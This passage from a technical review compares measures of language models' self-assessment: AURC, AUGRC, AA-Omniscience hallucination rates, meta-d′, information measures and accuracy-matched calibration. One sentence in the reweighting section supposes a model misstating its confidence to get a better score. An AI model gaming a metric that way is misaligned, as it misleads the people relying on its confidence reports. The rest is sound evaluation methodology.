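| AUGRC | 0.150 | 0.045 | L |

The AUGRC formula shows how much of Model L's advantage comes from accuracy. The second term, ½(1 − *a*)², is the score a model would get if its confidence ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one. For Model S, this is 0.080. Model L would score 0.050 even with random confidence. Model S therefore couldn't beat Model L on AUGRC by improving its self-assessment unless it also solved more tasks.

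Subtracting the perfect score from AUGRC and rescaling as before gives exactly 2(1 − AUROC), so the rescaled version contains no information beyond AUROC. The rescaled AURC still depends slightly on accuracy. For the version of Model S with 90% accuracy and an unchanged AUROC of 0.71, it is 0.50 instead of 0.55, a small difference compared with the fall in excess AURC from 0.168 to 0.048.

### Why AURC can reward the worse model

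Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that summarizes selective prediction over all cut-offs:

- It should respond both to accuracy and to how well confidence ranks the answers.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- Its treatment of the ranking should be as easy to interpret as AUROC.
- It should work with any kind of confidence score, including scores that aren't probabilities.
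- It should work with other measures of error besides right or wrong.

In their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five criteria. AUROC fails the first because it does not account for accuracy. AURC fails the second and third because it gives too much weight to high-confidence failures.

AURC gives extra weight to confident failures because it divides the number of errors by the number of tasks answered. If only the model's most confident answer is wrong, the error rate is 100% when it answers one task and 50% when it answers two. In a set of 1,000 tasks, a failure at the top of the confidence ranking adds about 11 times as much to AURC as a failure in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

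This can put the worse model ahead. Suppose two models each answer ten questions. We rank each model's answers by confidence and average its risk over coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

| | Ranks of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| Model B | 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

Model B is less accurate than Model A, and its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It still has the better AURC because the answer Model A is most confident in is wrong, but AUGRC ranks Model A higher.

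Traub and colleagues found the same fault in real results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One confidence method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC. Much of this came from a handful of confident failures out of 446. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may exaggerate the effect of faulty answer keys. As with AUROC, this could matter more for accurate models.

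Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence methods on six image datasets, using both AURC and AUGRC. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which methods made the top three on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable across 500 resamplings of the test images, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences. Because the study compared confidence methods on image classifiers, it doesn't show how often the choice of measure would change a comparison between generations of language models.

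### Should the measure include accuracy?

The first of the five requirements suits someone choosing a system to use, but it rules out any score that measures only self-assessment. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue for including accuracy in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, on the grounds that AUROC comparisons are fair only when the underlying predictions are the same and that AURC is the reliable choice when they differ.

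Their main evidence comes from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on 10,000 images. They created damaged versions of its results by counting the correct predictions with the lowest confidence as wrong, leaving every confidence value unchanged. The damaged versions are no more accurate than the original at any cut-off, so a measure of selective prediction shouldn't score them as better. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy and AURC they report.

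| Correct predictions turned into errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.00438 | 0.0033 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.00439 | 0.0032 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.00456 | 0.0029 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.00605 | 0.0030 |

AUROC improves with every round of damage, while AURC gets worse, as it should. Excess AURC is also better for all three damaged versions than for the original, which supports Ding and colleagues' view that it shares AUROC's problem. Like AURC, AUGRC would pass this test, because adding failures without changing the ranking can only raise the number of wrong answers accepted.

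Ding and colleagues call the AUROC results misleading, and they are for someone deciding which classifier to deploy. But AUROC correctly reflects the confidence scores, because all the added failures have low confidence and so confidence separates right from wrong predictions better in the damaged versions. The experiment shows that a worse model can have better discrimination, which is a good reason to report accuracy beside AUROC but not to treat AURC as a measure of self-assessment.

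In their own study of model size, they report that selective prediction, measured by AURC, changed considerably with model complexity, while calibration hardly changed. But AURC depends partly on accuracy, so it would change with size even if the larger models' confidence were no more informative.

AUROC and AURC agree more closely when the models being compared have the same accuracy. Ding and colleagues prove that, for two such models, one has the better ROC curve at every point exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve at every point. If the curves cross, AUROC and AURC can still disagree, because AURC gives more weight to the most confident answers.

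### Scoring a model's own abstentions

A risk-coverage curve needs an answer and a confidence value for every task. Some tests instead score the model's decision whether to answer, much as Barkan and colleagues' paid contracts did for coding tasks. One closely watched example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models had to answer from memory. The instructions told them to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. Another model then graded each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. From these grades the firm calculates a "hallucination rate":

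hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

One abstention score is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get fully right, including those it declined or got partly right. The formula leaves out right answers, so the denominator shrinks as a model gets more questions right.

| Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
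| 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The second model has the higher hallucination rate but gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. It is wrong on 13% of the questions it answers, compared with 43% for the first model.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose Models S and L both answer only when they are at least 70% confident. Model S declines 500 of its 1,000 tasks and gets 400 right and 100 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100/600, or 17%. Model L's confidence never falls below 85%, so it answers all 1,000 tasks and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. It has the same number of wrong answers as Model S and 500 more right ones, but its hallucination rate is 100%.

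A low rate doesn't require self-knowledge either. If Model S declined half its tasks at random, it would get 300 right and 200 wrong, and its rate would be 200/700, or 29%. Without any abstention, the rate would be 100%. Model S lowers its rate by 83 points when it uses its confidence to decide which tasks to decline, but 71 of those points come from declining half the tasks and only 12 from how it chooses them.

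The firm's main score for the benchmark, now called the net score, handles this better. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Under the 70% rule, Model S would score 30 and Model L 80. Answering raises a model's score on average whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right, so Model L gets its best net score by answering everything, which also gives it the worst possible hallucination rate.

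When other models score poorly, a model can rank highly on the net score just by abstaining. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. Like AUGRC, the net score rewards both knowledge and judgement, so a rise in it isn't evidence of better self-assessment.

### What the AA-Omniscience results show

The rates are easiest to interpret when two models have the same accuracy, because the denominators are equal. In the 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort each answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 was therefore wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%.

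A low rate can be misleading when models differ in accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Its rate works out at about 49%, nearly twice Haiku's.

Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the firm's broader intelligence index but guessed often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B guessed less.

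In October 2026 the firm released a revised test with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the leading models on each measure, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) adds the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 5.5. Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score determine the third, so the missing figures can be calculated. The results below are for each model's highest effort setting, and rounding makes some of them uncertain by about a point.

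| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate of the three models, has the highest hallucination rate. This is partly because the denominator is small, but the model also gave over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. It did, however, answer nine more questions correctly in every 100.

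Dropping answers at random couldn't have produced this difference. If Fable 5.1 had done that until it answered as few questions as Carbon, it would have been right on about 48% of the questions and wrong on about 15%, while Carbon was right on 59% and wrong on 5%. Caution alone might still explain the difference, because Fable 5.1 might have matched Carbon by dropping its least confident answers. The published results don't include the confidence values needed to check this.

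Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, which means its accuracy was below 50%. At the high end, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, a rate of 59%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. If GPT-6.2 Astra was at least as accurate as Opus 5.5, it answered no more than about a fifth of the questions incorrectly. A reader who saw only the 59% might well mistake it for the share of answers that are false.

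According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the revised test dropped questions that had become too easy, replaced others and corrected faulty ones, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Dropping easy questions that a model had been getting right lowers its accuracy and net score but doesn't change its hallucination rate. The new and corrected questions can raise or lower that rate.

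The clearest sign of progress comes from two OpenAI models that the firm compared in September 2026, before the revision. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate falls from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rises by four points. The number of wrong answers must have fallen by nearly half or more, whatever the two models' exact accuracies, so a shrinking denominator can't explain the lower rate.

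Greater caution alone can't explain it either, because a model that only declined more often would have lost some right answers, and GPT-6 Astra gained some. It may have known more facts and been more willing to decline, or it may have become better at recognizing which facts it lacked. To distinguish these explanations, the firm would have to make both models answer the questions they declined. If GPT-6 Astra had better discrimination, its forced answers would be wrong far more often than the ones it chose to give, by a larger margin than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

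## Measures from psychology that adjust for task performance

Even if two models had to answer every question, one model's confidence might separate right answers from wrong ones better only because that model does the task better. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure people's self-assessment. Fleming and Lau discuss Justin Kruger and David Dunning's finding that the people who did worst on various tests misjudged their own performance the most. Kruger and Dunning concluded that incompetence also makes people unable to notice it. A simpler explanation may be that someone with little information about the right answer also has little information about whether their own answer is right, so their self-ratings should be noisier even if they use that information as well as anyone else.

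Fleming and Lau therefore distinguish discrimination from metacognitive efficiency, which is how informative confidence is relative to what a person's task performance would allow.

### Why better performance makes confidence more informative

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, describes this link mathematically. Suppose a person sees a grid of X's and O's, says which letter is more common, and rates their confidence from 1 to 4. Choosing the letter is the type 1 task, and judging whether that choice was right is the type 2 task.

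The theory assumes that each grid gives the person a certain amount of evidence, a single number that tends to be higher when X's are more common. Noise makes this number vary, with a normal distribution of the same width for both kinds of grid. The person answers "X" if the evidence is above a cut-off and "O" if it is below. The distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

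d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of X grids that the person calls X, and the false-alarm rate is the share of O grids that they call X. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal distribution. Someone with rates of 84% and 16% has a d′ of 2 and an accuracy of 84%. A person who says "X" whenever they are in doubt might have rates of 98% and 50%. Their d′ is still 2 because their evidence is equally good, but their worse cut-off lowers their accuracy to 74%.

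An ideal observer bases confidence on how far the evidence is from the cut-off. As d′ increases, the evidence for right answers moves further from the cut-off, while most errors stay close to it. The ideal observer's AUROC therefore rises with accuracy, as the table shows for an observer who favours neither letter.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
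| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

In the earlier example with three groups of tasks, confidence reflected only the difficulty of the task, and AUROC fell as the model improved. In this example, every grid is equally hard and confidence reflects the evidence from each one. Higher accuracy can therefore move AUROC in either direction, and a correction designed for one situation may not work in the other.

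### Meta-d′ and the efficiency ratio

Galvin and colleagues showed in 2003 that calculating a d′ for the type 2 task, by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus, breaks the theory's assumptions. If the evidence for X and O grids has normal distributions of equal width, the evidence behind right and wrong answers can't have them too.

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed comparing people with the ideal observer instead. The method has four steps:

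1. Calculate d′ and the cut-off from the person's answers, ignoring confidence.
2. For each possible value of d′, work out the type 2 ROC curve that an ideal observer would produce.
3. Find the value whose curve best fits the person's actual confidence ratings. This is meta-d′.
4. Divide meta-d′ by d′.

An efficiency (meta-d′/d′) of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers, and 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost. Suppose two people both have the confidence curve of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, so both have an AUROC of 0.66 and a meta-d′ of 1. The first is right 69% of the time and the second 84%, so their d′ values are 1 and 2. The first person's efficiency is therefore 1 and the second's is 0.5, although their AUROCs are equal.

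The ratio can exceed 1 if a person gets more information after answering, for instance by realizing that they pressed the wrong button. Mixing easy and hard trials also inflates the ratio, because the method assumes that all trials are equally hard. AI benchmarks almost always mix easy and hard questions. Suppose d′ is 0 on half the trials and 3 on the other half. An ideal observer would be right 72% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.15 and an expected AUROC of 0.68. The actual AUROC would be 0.70, because most errors come from the hard trials, where the evidence is usually weak. The ratio would be about 1.1, even though the observer had no extra information.

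### Does the ratio remove the effect of performance?

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on existing data from people doing two-choice visual tasks. Task difficulty varied in three of the datasets, which should change task performance but not people's ability to judge their own answers. The table gives the average change in four of the measures from the hardest to the easiest condition, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

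| Measure | Change when the task gets easier |
|---|---|
| AUROC | +2.29 |
| meta-d′ | +2.47 |
| meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 |
| meta-d′ divided by d′ | −0.18 |

Dividing by d′ removes most of the effect of task performance and slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ overcorrects more, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) also advises against subtraction when independence from task performance matters. Rahnev concludes that the ratio is still a good default, though no measure is perfect. The ratio rises somewhat when people report higher confidence overall. It is also unstable when d′ is near zero, so Rahnev recommends tasks on which people are right at least 69% of the time.

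The ratio is also noisy. When the same people repeated a task on different days, with 400 trials a day, the agreement between their ratios was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. Noise is less of a problem for AI models, because researchers can run thousands of trials.

Two features of the validation limit how far it applies to AI. Rahnev excluded people with accuracy above 95%, a level that leading models now reach on many benchmarks. Rahnev also compared the same people on easier and harder versions of a task. Comparing a small model with a large one is more like comparing two different people, so a ratio that stays steady as the images get clearer might still change with the observer's skill.

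### Open questions have no d′

Most AI benchmarks also don't offer a choice between two options, which was a problem for *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters give short factual answers to 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, settings that control how randomly it picks its words, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence in each answer as the average log-probability of its tokens.

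The first version of the study used the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. But open questions have no equivalent of calling an O grid "X", so there is no type 1 hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′. Cacioli had used right and wrong answers in place of the two stimuli, so d′ and meta-d′ came from the same table of confidence and correctness.

If high confidence on a solved task counts as a hit and high confidence on a failed one as a false alarm, d′ is z(0.67) − z(0.25) = 1.11 for Model S and z(0.81) − z(0.70) = 0.36 for Model L. With only two confidence levels, meta-d′ has to be calculated from the same percentages, so it equals d′. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is therefore exactly 1 for both models, although Model S's confidence is far more informative.

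With more confidence levels, the ratio can differ from 1, but only because confidence varies by different amounts among right and wrong answers. In Cacioli's data, the ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of this difference. Cacioli withdrew the ratio in the second version of the paper, and the comparison between models changed direction. *Metacognition in LLMs*, published in July 2026, still repeats the first version's claim that AUROC and the ratio rank the models in opposite orders.

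### Normalized metacognitive information

The replacement comes from information theory and works for any kind of question:

normalized metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of the model's results, meaning how uncertain we are whether an answer is right before seeing its confidence. For a model with accuracy *a*,

H(correct) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

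I(correct; confidence) is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. The measure is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if it identifies every error.

For Model S, the entropy is 0.971 bits. It is 0.722 bits among high-confidence tasks and 0.971 among low-confidence tasks, for an average of 0.846. Confidence therefore removes 0.125 bits, or 13% of the uncertainty. For Model L, it removes only 1%, lowering the entropy from 0.469 bits to 0.464.

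Chance patterns in a finite sample inflate the mutual information. Cacioli corrected for this by shuffling the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracting the information that remained. The measure does not require normal distributions. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) applied measures from the same family to people deciding whether faces match.

But dividing by the entropy corrects only for the base rate. Unlike the ratio, it doesn't compare the model with an ideal observer, so the score still depends on accuracy, as the Brier skill score does. In the three-group example, the weaker model scores 0.48 and the stronger one 0.15. For Model S and its later versions, the score falls from 0.13 at 60% accuracy to 0.10 at 90%. Cacioli acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish poor self-monitoring from errors that are harder to spot.

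### A perfect correlation that depended on the grader

In the second version of the study, the ranking by information was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy. These are the results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Accuracy | Normalized information |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 0.328 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 42.8% | 0.292 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 0.276 |
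| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 0.143 |

The rank correlation was −1.00, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect reversal has a one in 24 chance of arising by luck. Mistral and Llama Base also differed in accuracy by only about five questions out of 5,000. If they had swapped places, the correlation would have been −0.80.

The bigger problem was the grading. Three of the models' answers came from an earlier study, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026). A human check of 1,200 marks in that study found that the automatic grader often rejected correct answers, with a missed-match rate of 30.1%, but seldom accepted wrong ones. The usual causes were incomplete lists of accepted answers and wordy replies. Cacioli judged that this wouldn't affect comparisons between conditions, because a model's answers are similarly wordy at every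 temperature. That reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons between models, since some are wordier than others.

The third version, from late July 2026, used a more lenient grader. The correlation with accuracy weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to 0.00 on Natural Questions. Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse relationship and attributed most of it to a grader that had penalized the wordiest model. In the second version, Mistral's confidence had been the most informative of the four in every subject area reported. After the correction, Llama Base's confidence was more informative than Mistral's in all six areas.

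Even the corrected marks contain many errors. When people checked another 630 replies from seven models, they found that 18.4% of the answers the new grader still rejected were right. This share varied between models by a factor of 2.4, so the ranking could change again.

After the correction, the highest model score was still about twice the lowest, and Gemma still came last on both sets of questions. Confidence was still least informative on science and technology questions for all four models.

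Ranking the four models by information also gave the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they gained from selective prediction. If a model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for Llama Base, 24 for Llama Instruct and 17 for Gemma. Gemma had the highest accuracy of these three on all questions (62.7%), but Llama Instruct was more accurate on the selected half (82.8% against 80.1%). The agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are calculated from the same confidence values and marks.

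As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, accuracy fell but information hardly changed for three of the four models (the exception was Llama Base). A model can therefore get worse at answering without getting worse at flagging its errors. The earlier study found that AUROC rose with temperature in all six pairings of model and question set, but it used the faulty marks and a wider range of temperatures.

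For comparing the models, the new measure added nothing to AUROC. The two ranked the four models identically on both sets of questions.

### Two-choice tasks for language models

The ratio is easier to defend when the task has only two options. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three such tasks: deciding whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and each completed at least 10,000 trials per task.

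The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models lost some of the evidence behind their answers when assessing themselves. AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC changed from task to task along with d′, but the ratio stayed about the same. Judged by AUROC alone, both models would have seemed better at assessing themselves on some tasks than on others. Mistral's ratio varied between tasks by up to 0.20.

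When the models did the same task, however, AUROC and the ratio led to much the same conclusions. GPT-5's d′ on the deleted-word task was more than twice that of either other model, but its ratio was also somewhat higher, so its better AUROC wasn't misleading. The two measures gave opposite rankings when the study compared two models on different tasks. Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task.

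The study therefore shows that the adjustment can matter, but not that it changes comparisons between smaller and larger models on a shared benchmark. The sentences also varied in difficulty, which may have inflated the ratios.

### The rating scale changes the score

Dai and Wang's *Beyond 0–100* (2026) tested whether a model's measured efficiency depends on the confidence scale. Models rated their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems on scales such as 0–20, 0–100 and 60–100. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most frequent numbers made up at least 78% of its ratings. The table gives the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ for five of the models.

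| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Every model tested had a higher ratio on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. Even changing the upper limit from 100 to 97 slightly lowered the ratio for every model.

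These ratios have the same flaw as the first version of Cacioli's study. None of the question sets consists of two-choice tasks, and the formulas for d′ and meta-d′ both use the shares of right and wrong answers given with confidence above a threshold. If both formulas used the same threshold, the ratio would always be 1. The ratios therefore don't measure how much of the available evidence each model used.

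The scale may still affect how informative confidence is, because meta-d′ itself was also higher on the 0–20 scale for every model. As Dai and Wang calculate it, meta-d′ measures how well high confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The results for the 60–100 scale are harder to interpret, because some of the drop may come from how Dai and Wang converted the replies. They converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so it exceeds the lower threshold only on the 0–100 scale.

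The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison by model size. Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) has a higher ratio than Scout (109 billion) whenever both use the same scale, but Scout's 0.83 on the 0–20 scale is higher than Maverick's 0.82 on the 0–100 scale. Someone comparing two studies that used different scales could conclude that the smaller model was more efficient.

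## Comparing models after matching their accuracy

An accuracy-matched comparison gives both models the same proportion of right and wrong answers before scoring their confidence, whereas the corrections described so far adjust the score and leave each model's results unchanged. Yang and colleagues, who described the two always-certain models, built three such comparisons into a method they call ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation). They used it to look for ranking reversals, cases in which the model with the lower raw calibration error has the higher error after matching.

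### Three ways to match two models

- Shared-outcome matching keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. On those questions, their accuracy is equal by construction.
- Reweighting keeps every question but changes how much each one counts. If the more accurate model has accuracy *a* and the less accurate one has accuracy *t*, each right answer from the more accurate model gets a weight of *t*/*a* and each wrong answer a weight of (1 − *t*)/(1 − *a*). Its weighted accuracy is then *t*.
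- Shared-answer judging pools the two models' answers to each question and asks both models how likely each answer in the pool is to be right.

Matching Model L's accuracy to Model S's 60% means counting each task Model L solved as two thirds of a task and each task it failed as four. The result then depends heavily on a few failures. By a standard formula for effective sample size, Model L's 1,000 reweighted tasks are equivalent to only 500 equally weighted ones.

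Yang and colleagues compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They also compared Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on and off, and GPT-OSS models at high and low reasoning effort. They tested factual knowledge with FreshQA and TriviaQA, and reasoning with GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro. They measured confidence by the model's stated percentage, by P(True), or by the share of ten answers that agreed with the first.

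### How often the rankings reversed

The earlier correlation of −0.67 between accuracy gaps and raw ECE gaps comes from eight pairs of models on the five datasets, with a 95% interval of −0.81 to −0.45. Matching changed many of the raw rankings. In the comparisons by size, which covered three pairs on five datasets, between 0% and 53% (eight of 15) of the rankings reversed, depending on the kind of matching, the confidence method and the measure. In the comparisons of thinking modes, the reversal rate reached 65% for agreement among answers under shared-answer judging. For stated confidence, it reached 60% under reweighting and 50% under shared-outcome matching.

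The ECEs for stated confidence on MMLU-Pro show what happens to individual pairs.

| Model | Accuracy | Raw | Reweighted | Shared outcomes | Shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.283 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.6% | 0.230 | 0.436 | 0.280 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 70.9% | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.114 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 85.6% | 0.126 | 0.261 | 0.127 | 0.163 |

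The larger Qwen2.5 has about half the raw ECE of the smaller one, but after reweighting the two are almost equal. Thinking halves Qwen3's raw ECE, but the thinking version is slightly worse under both reweighting and shared-outcome matching. The larger model and the thinking version still do better in shared-answer judging.

Reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points, but larger differences didn't make them more common still. Some were probably noise. At least one kind of matching reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of 120 combinations of model pair, dataset and confidence method, but each combination had three chances to reverse. When Yang and colleagues required both the raw gap and the matched gap to be clearly different from zero, the number fell to 31, still about a quarter of the combinations.

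A few of the published figures are also doubtful. On LiveBench, for example, Llama 3.1 70B has exactly the same raw ECE and Brier score for stated confidence as for P(True), which looks like a copying error.

### The case for matching outcomes

The argument for ACE has three steps:

1. Raw calibration error depends on accuracy as well as on confidence.
2. A comparison of raw calibration errors can therefore mislead us about which of two models judges itself better.
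3. We should therefore give the models the same mix of right and wrong answers before comparing them.

Two papers provide good independent evidence for the first step. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every model size. Calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards this nearly fixed confidence. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) also found lower calibration error in more accurate models and attributed the gains mainly to accuracy.

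Calibration error doesn't always depend on accuracy, however. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found no correlation between the two in settings where its theory predicts good calibration. This fits the earlier point that solving more tasks doesn't improve the ECE of a model that is already calibrated.

The second step follows if "mislead" means misleading about why the two models' ECE differs. Model L does have a lower ECE, but that doesn't show whether it is better at self-assessment than Model S or just solves more tasks.

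The third step is the weak one because researchers can control for accuracy in many ways, and selecting or weighting tasks by their outcome has a serious side effect.

### Matching by outcome penalizes justified confidence

Suppose we reweight both Model L and a corrected version of it, whose confidence levels equal its true success rates of 0.9125 and 0.85, to an accuracy of 60%.

| Model | ECE at its own accuracy | ECE at a weighted accuracy of 60% |
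|---|---|---|
| Model S | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model L | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Model L, stating its true success rates | 0 | 0.30 |

The corrected model's probabilities are exactly right, while Model S is ten points overconfident at both of its levels. After reweighting, however, the corrected model appears three times as badly calibrated as Model S. The corrected model's probabilities correctly predicted that it would solve about 90% of its tasks, but reweighting makes that prediction look overconfident.

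The size of the penalty is easy to calculate. Let *d* be a model's mean confidence on right answers minus its mean confidence on wrong ones. For a model with no underconfident bins, reweighting from accuracy *a* down to *t* raises the ECE by

(*a* − *t*)(1 − *d*)

For the corrected Model L, *d* is only 0.007, so the penalty is nearly the whole 30-point difference in accuracy. The penalty disappears only if *d* is 1, which means the model gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one.

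Yang and colleagues derive the same expression in their appendix, but they use it to calculate how much an overconfident model's ECE falls when its accuracy rises and its confidence on right answers and on wrong answers stays fixed. Reweighting adds that amount back, even if the more accurate model got its low ECE another way.

The penalty is large enough to explain the Qwen3 result. Thinking lowered raw ECE by 0.125, and reweighting raised the thinking version's ECE by 0.135. If that version was overconfident at every level, reweighting would also have raised the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy and the same *d* from 0 to 0.135. The reversal is therefore not evidence that thinking made Qwen3's self-assessment worse. Reweighting added 0.206 to the larger Qwen2.5 model's ECE, which was still slightly lower than the smaller model's.

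The ranking also depends on which model we reweight. ACE lowers the more accurate model's accuracy to match the other's. If we instead raise Model S to 90%, its ECE becomes 0.15 because it now looks underconfident, and Model L ranks as better calibrated with an ECE of 0.03. The same answers give opposite rankings at 60% and 90% accuracy.

A model could also score better under this rule by misstating its confidence. To get a reweighted ECE of zero, Model L would have to state 63% confidence on the tasks where its accuracy is 91%, and 49% on those where its accuracy is 85%. Its real ECE would then be about 0.30.

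Forecasters have known about this problem for some time. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated one forecaster who used all the available information and another who added a large constant to every forecast. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the second's was 6.96. But on the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the second did better, with 1.61 against 2.12. Lerch and colleagues also explain that a proper scoring rule stops being proper if its weights depend on the outcome. The weights in ACE's reweighted Brier score do depend on it.

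### Matching on shared outcomes

Keeping only the tasks that both models solved or both failed causes a similar distortion, but its direction is harder to predict. Suppose Model L solves every task that Model S solves. The two models share 600 successes and 100 failures, and matching discards the 300 tasks that only Model L solved. Model L loses 300 successes and Model S loses 300 failures, so both end up with an accuracy of 86%. If each model's confidence on the remaining tasks is typical for tasks with that outcome, matching would raise the ECE of perfectly calibrated versions of the two models from zero to 0.04 for Model L and 0.21 for the less accurate Model S.

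*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared three models on the MMLU-Pro questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. It measured confidence with probes trained on the models' internal activations. The larger models had worse Brier scores on these questions, and the paper concludes that larger models tend to be worse calibrated when accuracy is equal.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on shared outcomes |
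|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 36.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 68.0% | 54.3% |

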